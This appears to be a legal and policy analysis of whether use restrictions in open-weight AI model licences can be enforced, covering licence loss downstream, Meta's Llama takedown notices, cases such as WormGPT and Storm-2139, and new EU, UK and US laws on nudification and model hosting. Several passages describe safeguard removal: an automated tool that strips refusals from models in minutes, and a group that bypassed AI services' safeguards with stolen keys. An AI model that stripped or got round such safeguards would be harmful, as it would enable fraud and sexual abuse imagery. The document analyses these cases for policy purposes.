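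Only 21.2% of the models in the sample had an acceptable use policy. For 17.8%, the policy was part of a custom licence such as Llama's, and the other 3.4% were Gemma models. Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would have nearly doubled the figure, but a policy that users are never shown is unlikely to affect what they do.

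If copyright covers a model, nobody else may copy it without the owner's permission. The 15% of models without a stated licence would therefore be legally more restricted than Llama, but people download them like any others.

Meta has dropped use restrictions for at least one new model. The Llama terms were unchanged in substance in August 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), but Meta released its newer open model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed this as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses". Many developers also prefer standard licences because they don't have to work out what each company forbids.

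### How restrictions disappear downstream

A ban on harmful uses can reach later users only if the people in between pass it on, and they rarely do. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the licences of 1.6 million models and traced the popular ones into about 136,000 GitHub repositories. They checked the code to confirm that each program loaded the model, then used a set of rules to compare the model's licence with the program's.

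The program's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a program. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, the category that includes use restrictions, and the program had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of programs that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept that type of licence, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms.

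The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers read the licences. Their rules require a program to include the model's original terms, even if the program's own code has a different licence. When they used a European Commission compatibility tool that lacks rules for AI licences, they found conflicts in only 3.2% of the links. Many programs also contain only code that downloads the model from its original Hugging Face page, and a permissive licence on that code does not change the model's licence. The 0.4% figure is therefore better evidence that developers don't mention the restrictions than that the restrictions have lost their legal force.

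Most of the conflicts seem to result from carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues calculate that developers could have fixed 86.4% of them by choosing a compatible licence, and suggest that many developers treat a model like an ordinary software library.

Developers also neglect the much lighter conditions of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Among applications built on models that had both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Including a text file takes little effort and restricts nobody. If so few developers do that, it seems optimistic to expect them to pass on a list of forbidden uses.

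### Why a ban may be unenforceable

The most basic problem is that copyright may not cover model weights. US copyright protects works by human authors and excludes purely functional things. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the weights, and their purpose is to make a computer produce certain outputs. Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights probably do not qualify. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who wrote that weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions". No court has settled the question, and courts outside the US could answer it differently. If weights have no copyright, people don't need the developer's permission to copy them, so the developer can't attach conditions to that permission.

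Even if copyright protects model weights, breaking a licence's ban on phishing may not infringe it. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are promises about other behaviour. Breaking a covenant is a breach of contract but not an infringement. *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms prohibited. The appeals court held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term relates to one of the owner's rights under copyright law, such as the right to copy, and that the ban on automatic play did not. A court might well treat a ban on phishing in the same way, since the harm has nothing to do with copying the model.

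The developer would then have to rely on a contract. Some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy, but this objection applies less to a ban on fraud. The greater difficulty is showing that the user agreed to the contract.

US courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), for example, an appeals court refused to hold people to terms they would have seen only by scrolling past the download button. A developer can avoid this problem by making people accept the terms before they download a model. But someone who publishes a compressed copy may not ask for acceptance, in which case the people who download that copy haven't agreed to the terms. Chae and colleagues point out that most model cards don't mention a use policy.

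A developer can also undermine its own ban by putting it in a separate use policy while releasing the model under a permissive licence. Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights without requiring them to accept further terms, and it lists everything they must do when they redistribute the work. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no room for extra limits on use. The seller of a phishing service built on a Qwen model could point out that Alibaba's usage policy conflicts with its Apache licence, and would probably win on the basis of the licence. Adding a ban to Apache 2.0 itself would not be easy, because the usual definition of open source excludes licences that discriminate between fields of use.

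Finally, a developer can enforce a ban only against breaches it knows about, and it can't see how people use an open-weight model. Even if it suspects a paid service of a breach, it would have to find the seller, and it would need more than a lineage test on the service's answers to prove the breach.

### The case for use restrictions

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed use restrictions in licences as a legally enforceable "complement to governmental legislation". Legislatures can't anticipate every harmful use of every model, but developers know what their own models can do and can write suitable terms. The paper also treats licences as a way for AI researchers to establish norms of responsible use, which could matter even if no one enforces the licences in court.

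McDuff and colleagues think that the growing variety of licences confuses users and makes the licences less effective. They recommend standard clauses, with some adjustment for fields such as medicine. Standard clauses would help a company that uses models from ten developers and would otherwise have to compare ten lists of prohibited uses. Software could also check more easily whether each derivative of a model had kept the licence.

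Chae and colleagues accept many of the legal objections and propose a new licence to deal with them. They would start from Apache 2.0, extend it to rights other than copyright, and include the acceptable use policy in the licence. That would resolve the conflict between Apache's permission and a separate policy. The new licence would not make anyone agree to its terms, and it could not create copyright in weights if the law doesn't recognise it.

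One proposal for enforcing these licences relies less on courts. A platform could make people acknowledge the restrictions before downloading a model, users could report breaches, and the platform could remove or hide models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures are sensible, but the platform would do most of the enforcement, and it could do the same under its own rules. The licence helps mainly by making the developer's wishes clear.

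Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses to forbid. They note that companies also use these terms against competitors and critics. The Llama 2 licence, for instance, barred people from using the model's output to improve most other language models, a restriction Meta later lifted. Midjourney, which runs a closed image generator, once threatened to pursue users who knowingly infringed someone's copyright. Researchers complained that this discouraged them from testing whether the model reproduced protected images. A law would apply to everyone, including people who had never seen a licence.

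California has tried to combine the two approaches. Its AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to build in the ability to add a hidden marker to AI-made content, and to require licensees by contract to keep that ability. A provider that learns a licensee has removed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the duty to stop comes from the statute, it avoids some of the doubts about private terms. But the provider still has to find out about the removal, and revoking a licence does not delete the licensee's copy of the model.

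### Meta's notices over Llama

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama models to approved researchers who agreed to a noncommercial licence. About a week later a user of 4chan posted a link to the complete files, and copies soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Whoever leaked the files had probably broken an agreement with Meta, but the people who downloaded them from 4chan had made no such agreement, so Meta relied on copyright.

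Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice dated 20 March, objecting to a repository that hosted its models or helped people download them. Meta said that most of the repository's copies also infringed, so GitHub took down the whole network of 403 repositories (GitHub, 2023). Meta did not have to prove that copyright protected its weights, because GitHub does not usually decide whether a copyright claim is valid. Some of the people affected began to contest the notices, and Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the model spread. In July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

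Meta tried again in 2026. In May, the project behind Weidmann's tool for removing refusals announced that it had received a legal notice from a company representing Meta. The project removed every Llama derivative from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon, a site that summarises online discussions. By that month, people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, which users had downloaded 13 million times, Weidmann told the Financial Times in a report carried by The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

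Meta got what it asked for without going to court, probably because the project was public and its leader uses his own name. The effect on supply was small. The project kept its tool online, copied its code to a German site and said it was working on ways to distribute models without depending on any one provider. Other people's Llama derivatives were not in its repositories, and the Financial Times had used the tool to make a new one in less than ten minutes.

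### No lawsuits over harmful use

As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its ban on harmful uses, and no such case seems to have followed. They consider Stable Diffusion an obvious opportunity for such a suit. Nearly all licences for open image generators contain terms that would prohibit sexual images of people without their consent, and many people have openly used the models to make such images. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several nudification websites in 2024, but under a state law and on the public's behalf.

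Some of these developers are among the richest companies in the world, so cost doesn't fully explain the lack of lawsuits. Henderson and Lemley suspect that the weakness of the legal case matters more. If a developer sued and lost, the court might rule that nobody owns model weights, which would also endanger the developer's commercial terms. Winning would bring little money, because most of the people who make these images couldn't pay damages. A company therefore has good reasons to keep the terms and mention them to regulators without ever testing them in court.

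### The removal of models of Xi Jinping singing

A platform can act on a licence without waiting for the licensor. In 2023 Hugging Face removed several models that could generate singing in the voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder of the platform personally removed one of the models and gave two reasons. Making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate software that the model depended on, and impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules.

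The co-founder did not have to show that the software's terms were enforceable, that the uploader had agreed to them or that anyone had suffered a loss. A platform can generally remove what it likes, so the most practical power that use restrictions provide is to justify a removal, even if the licence would fail in court.

Licence terms are also easy to abuse. Hugging Face removed singing models of Xi Jinping but left similar ones of Joe Biden online, and 404 Media questioned whether it was treating Xi differently. China had recently blocked the platform, which Hugging Face called "regrettable". There is no proof that this influenced the removals, but a platform with hundreds of rarely enforced licence terms can usually find one to justify removing whatever it wants. Removing satire of a head of state is also a strange priority when the same platform hosts models made for sexual abuse. A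 platform that removes models for breaching licence terms should at least say which term it applied and apply it to everyone.

### Whom a licence restrains

Lawful companies have reason to follow licences because they have money to lose, customers who ask questions and lawyers who read the terms. For example, CrowdStrike, a security company, reproduces the Llama 3.1 licence in its product documentation. If Meta ended a company's licence, the company would have to remove Llama from its products or risk a lawsuit, and few would count on a court ruling that copyright doesn't cover model weights.

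Bans on criminal use have almost no effect on lawful companies, which would avoid those uses anyway. A security company, for example, was never likely to run a phishing service. Use restrictions affect lawful companies mainly when they forbid something legal, such as giving medical advice, which some responsible AI licences prohibit. The GitHub figures also suggest that many small developers ignore licences, so licences only partly restrain even lawful users.

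The licence is unlikely to deter someone already committing fraud or extortion. They already risk prison, and the licence adds only the risk of a civil claim. That claim would depend on a doubtful copyright, and a company that has never sued over such misuse would have to bring it. The licence also does little to help the police, who don't need a developer's permission to investigate a crime.

Use restrictions could do more against businesses that fall between these groups, which operate openly and profit from uses that are harmful but not clearly illegal. A company that sells a nudification app has a name, a bank account and contracts with an app store and a cloud provider. In a country that has not banned such apps, a woman whose picture a customer has altered may have no claim against the company. The developer of the image model could tell the app store that the company had broken its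 licence, and the store could remove the app without a court case, much as Hugging Face removed the Xi models. The developer would need to know that the app used its model and care enough to complain. It would also need to have chosen a licence with use restrictions, which most developers of popular models have not done.

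## Prosecutions, lawsuits and the legal duties of platforms

No AI developer seems to have sued anyone for breaking a licence's ban on harmful uses, but police, prosecutors and companies have used other laws against people who sell or run abusive AI services. They can take away a seller's website, money or liberty, which a hosting platform can't. They first have to connect the service to a person or company, but in the best-known cases they didn't need to trace the model to do that.

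### How investigators found the sellers

Krebs on Security (2023) identified the creator of the original WormGPT from traces he had left online. He sold the service on HackForums, which lets members look up a user's earlier accounts. His first nickname there also belonged to a TikTok account, which led to an Instagram account under a real name in Porto. The 23-year-old programmer readily gave an interview, in which he said that about 200 customers had paid and that other people had done most of the work. He also said that WormGPT ran on EleutherAI's GPT-J, but the journalist had already found him by then. WormGPT closed the same month, according to Information Security Buzz.

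The opposite happened with the two later products sold as WormGPT. Cato Networks identified the models behind both, and the hidden instructions of one included details of Mixtral's design. But TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025) gives only forum names for the sellers.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia as part of its case against a group it calls Storm-2139. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that members collected customers' login credentials that had leaked onto public sites, used them to get into AI services, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

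After the filings became public in January 2025, members began guessing who the ten were and blaming one another. Some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February Microsoft named four people, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the US but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing referrals to law enforcement. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* adds that Microsoft said the disruption had helped it investigate further.

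Microsoft described the lawsuit as a powerful deterrent only weeks after the filings became public, and Rapid7 still found a large trade in hijacked API keys in 2026.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) ties the defendants to web domains, code repositories and stolen keys. Microsoft didn't have to work out which model they used, because the model ran on its own computers. That also gave Microsoft a strong legal case, with claims such as computer fraud, trespass and bypassing technical protection that rest on the defendants' unauthorised use of its systems. A seller who runs Mixtral on a rented server isn't breaking into anyone's computer, so Mistral AI would have no such claims.

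One part of Microsoft's approach would also apply to open models. To bring foreign defendants before a court in Virginia, Microsoft pointed out that organisations there manage all web addresses ending in .org and .net, and that the group had used both. A service built on an open-weight model also needs a web address if it has a public website.

Police caught another seller, a British man, after he told an undercover officer posing as a customer in a chat room that he could make child abuse images to order. He made the images from photographs of real children, using commercial character-design software with AI features. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

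Companies that advertise also expose themselves, because they want strangers to find them. 404 Media's *Meta Sues Nudify App That Keeps Advertising on Instagram* reports that CrushAI, a nudification app, had bought thousands of ads on Facebook and Instagram despite Meta's rules. In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind the app, Joy Timeline HK, in Hong Kong to keep the ads off Meta's services. Even a complete victory would have left the app running. Meta also promised to share information about such ads and accounts with other technology companies (Claims Journal, 2025), which could hurt the business more than the lawsuit.

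In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, which had together received more than 200 million visits in six months. The owners were in several countries, including Estonia, Serbia and the UK. By mid-2025, ten sites had gone offline or blocked Californians, and one operator had settled for $100,000 and a permanent ban on running such sites. The complaint discussed how people adapt open image models to make pornography, but the case was based on what the websites offered to the public.

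| Case | Identifying evidence | Role of model provenance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | An old nickname and linked social media accounts | None; the author named the model himself | Service closed, but others reused the name |
| British seller of abuse images (2024) | An offer to an undercover officer | None | 18 years in prison |
| San Francisco's suits (from 2024) | Public websites, some run by registered companies | Background only | Ten sites closed or blocked in California, and one settlement |
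| Storm-2139 (2025) | Domains, code repositories and stolen keys | None; Microsoft hosted the model | Website seized, four people named |
| CrushAI (2025) | Paid ads on Meta's own services | None | Lawsuit to stop the ads |

The five cases are a small and biased sample. They involve sellers who advertised, used a traceable nickname or broke into a large company's systems. More careful sellers may never appear in such a table, and police don't always disclose how they found someone.

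Knowing which model a suspect used can still matter after an arrest. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. Instagram had reported his account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passed the report to the police. Investigators had not found him through the model, but it became part of the evidence about how he had made the images.

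### The EU ban on nudification systems

Legislators have also started to ban the tools themselves, which could in theory give a model's origin more legal weight. On 2 December 2026 an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission had not proposed the ban. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added a version to a bill meant to simplify the AI Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release.

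The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the ban. For adults, it covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. It doesn't cover cartoons, or retouching an intimate picture without making it more explicit. A supplier breaks the ban in either of two situations:

1. Making the banned material is the system's intended purpose.
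2. The banned material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that doesn't require "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second test is based on what a system does, which a bill of materials can't show. A regulator can run a face-swap app and see whether it produces a nude image. Many of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested would probably fail. So would the image-editing models on Hugging Face that undressed a woman in an image when AI Forensics prompted them to, if they still have no safeguards.

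The ban is harder to apply to an adapter made to reproduce one woman's likeness, even if its page advertises it for pornography. The ban covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as only one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. Someone who puts the adapter into an app clearly supplies a system, but someone who only uploads the file may not. It would be useful for the Commission to settle this in its draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

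The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to banned practices, so a developer can't avoid a ban by publishing its system for free. When people get around a system's safeguards, the Act requires the developer to take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. The Act therefore doesn't seem to expect a developer to fix copies that people have already downloaded.

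The developer's actions before release therefore matter more. Its safeguards have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, unless those attempts involve significant technical modification. Fine-tuning a model on new data seems significant. It is less clear whether loading someone else's adapter or running an automated tool that removes refusals counts, since neither takes any skill. If regulators decide that such steps are too easy to count, developers of open image models could be responsible for much of what people do with those models.

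AlgorithmWatch (2026), a digital rights group, raised this concern in April, before the final text. It argued that suppliers who take appropriate precautions, and whose systems don't explicitly facilitate such images, should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks the system. The final text largely meets this concern by requiring only "reasonable and adequate" measures. But suppliers still have to plan for foreseeable jailbreaks, which AlgorithmWatch's proposal would not have required.

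The ban largely doesn't cover private users, because the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Whether a man who makes fake nudes of a colleague at home can be prosecuted therefore depends on each country's criminal law.

### Enforcing the ban against hosts

The regulation bans supplying or using these systems, and a platform that only stores other people's files probably does neither. The platform's duties come mainly from another EU law, the Digital Services Act, under which a host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about. It loses this protection if it learns of the material and doesn't act quickly. The new ban makes many nudification apps illegal in themselves, so a victim or campaign group can now report the app as well as the images.

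The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that, on the ban's first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of these apps. Hugging Face wasn't on the list, although Loupia reported that a French official had referred it to the Commission in July. The Commission reasons that most people reach the apps through app stores, with search engines as another route. That may be right about finished apps, but it leaves out Hugging Face, where many of their components come from.

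Suppliers who break the ban can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. People can complain to a regulator or go to court themselves, so victims can act without owning a copyright. The AI Act also covers suppliers outside the EU that offer systems there, as the marked-up text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows, but collecting a fine from an anonymous operator abroad would be harder.

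NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), published one day after the ban took effect, found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. This finding came too early to show much about how well enforcement will work, but it suggests that few operators chose to leave before they were forced to.

### UK offences for making and supplying tools

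The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The bill's definition of a tool included information in electronic form, so it would cover an adapter file whether or not the file counts as a complete system. It would also make possessing the file a crime, which neither a takedown nor the EU ban can do.

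Further offences cover nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gave police guidance on these offences. Investigators may well find an abusive tool on a suspect's computer before they can prove what the suspect made with it, and offences of this kind let them act on the tool alone.

Older UK laws cover phishing and malware, which none of these rules do. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to supply an article knowing that it is designed for fraud, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar offence for hacking tools. Both define articles to include programs and data, so they could apply to a model's weights. Prosecutors could probably use a WormGPT seller's advertisement for a phishing service as evidence of intent, but they would find it hard to show that the uploader of a general abliterated model meant it for crime.

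### US duties on images and on models

US federal law concentrates on the images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule. A woman shown in a sexual sample image on an adapter's page could use the law to have the image removed, but not the adapter that made it.

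The removal duty is still an important exception, because another federal law, Section 230, protects websites from most claims over what their users post.

California has gone further and regulated the distribution of models. AB 853, signed in October 2025, applies from January 2027 to websites that let Californians download the weights or source code of generative AI systems. These sites must not knowingly offer a system that omits the disclosures required by the state's AI Transparency Act from the content it creates. The required disclosures include a hidden marker in images, video and audio.

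The marker rule could be hard to apply to open image models, because their users can often skip the marking step. A platform might satisfy the law by offering only models that come with a program that adds the marker, or regulators might demand a marker trained into the weights. The word "knowingly" also gives platforms a reason not to test their models, since a site that never tests them can more easily say it didn't know. Even strict compliance would do little against crime, because a marker can help people recognise a fake image but doesn't prevent anyone from making one, and the rule doesn't cover phishing emails or malware.

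### Federal testing before release

Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, so a government has its best chance to influence one before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the US government early access to their most advanced models for cybersecurity tests. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on 5 August that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, citing three people familiar with the policy. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering models made by US companies, and said the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

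The policy may have changed about a week later. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the level of the most advanced systems. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is unclear from the public record whether open models are now included.

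Early testing is more valuable for an open model than for a closed model of the same capability, because a closed model's developer can add a safeguard after release if a test missed something. Exempting open models still had some logic, since the best ones were less capable than the best closed models and the administration didn't want to burden US developers competing with China.

Testing would have only an indirect effect on criminal repackaging. Software companies could learn from it that a model will soon be able to find certain flaws, which would give them time to fix their products. It would not stop anyone from removing the model's refusals after release. A voluntary US scheme is also unlikely to include Chinese models such as GLM-5.3, and a hobbyist's derivative would never go through it.

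### The case for and against duties on hosts

Supporters of stronger duties point out that a few platforms distribute most open models. Hugging Face can examine a popular app once, while thousands of potential victims can do nothing to protect themselves from it. The company can also afford to do this, especially if Nvidia buys it. The AI Forensics audit showed that voluntary moderation has a poor record. A law would also be a more accountable form of pressure than the payment companies' demands that prompted Civitai to act.

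Opponents reply that a platform facing large fines will remove anything doubtful, including some of the stripped models that security researchers use to study malware, because the researchers' complaints would do it less harm than a fine. Small hosts would struggle to pay for reviews that Hugging Face could afford, which might concentrate the market further. People would also move models elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's ban. If Hugging Face became strict too, the next copies could go to a host in a country with no such rules, or to file-sharing networks that have no owner to fine.

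The objection about mirrors is much stronger for files than for hosted apps, because storing a file is cheap. A free nudification app needs expensive chips every time someone uses it, and whoever pays for them usually wants customers, advertising or a card processor, and regulators can reach all of these. So legally requiring platforms to test popular image-editing apps before hosting them seems well worthwhile.

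For downloadable files, a duty to respond quickly to specific reports is easier to defend than a duty to search everything. A general search would catch careless uploaders but few determined ones. It would also require the platform to make millions of judgements about purpose from very little information. The EU's Digital Services Act already rules out part of such a duty by forbidding governments from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store.

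### Which duties depend on ancestry

Hardly any of these laws require a platform to know which model another one came from:

| Duty | What someone has to establish | Is ancestry needed? |
|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | The system's purpose, or what it produces and how well its safeguards work | No |
| Digital Services Act | Whether a reported item is illegal | No |
| UK offence for child abuse image tools | Whether someone made or adapted the tool for that use | No, but it could be evidence |
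| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Whether a reported image is intimate and lacks consent | No |
| California's rule for model hosts | Whether the system marks its output | No |
| California's rule for licensors | Whether a licensee has removed the marking ability from the developer's system | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Whether someone has modified a model enough to count as its new provider | Yes |

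The two duties that depend on a model's ancestry fall on developers rather than hosts. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Making an adapter or an abliterated model takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule will hardly ever apply to criminal repackaging.

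A model's ancestry could also help to prove a UK offence of adapting a tool. If an expert can identify the parent model and show that only the derivative reliably produces abuse images, that is good evidence that someone changed the parent to produce them. False positives would be much less of a problem than in a search of a whole platform, because the expert would be comparing two known files.

A host would need to trace models' ancestry routinely only if a law banned a particular model and all its derivatives, and none of these laws does. Such a ban would be hard to apply fairly because it could cover many harmless derivatives.
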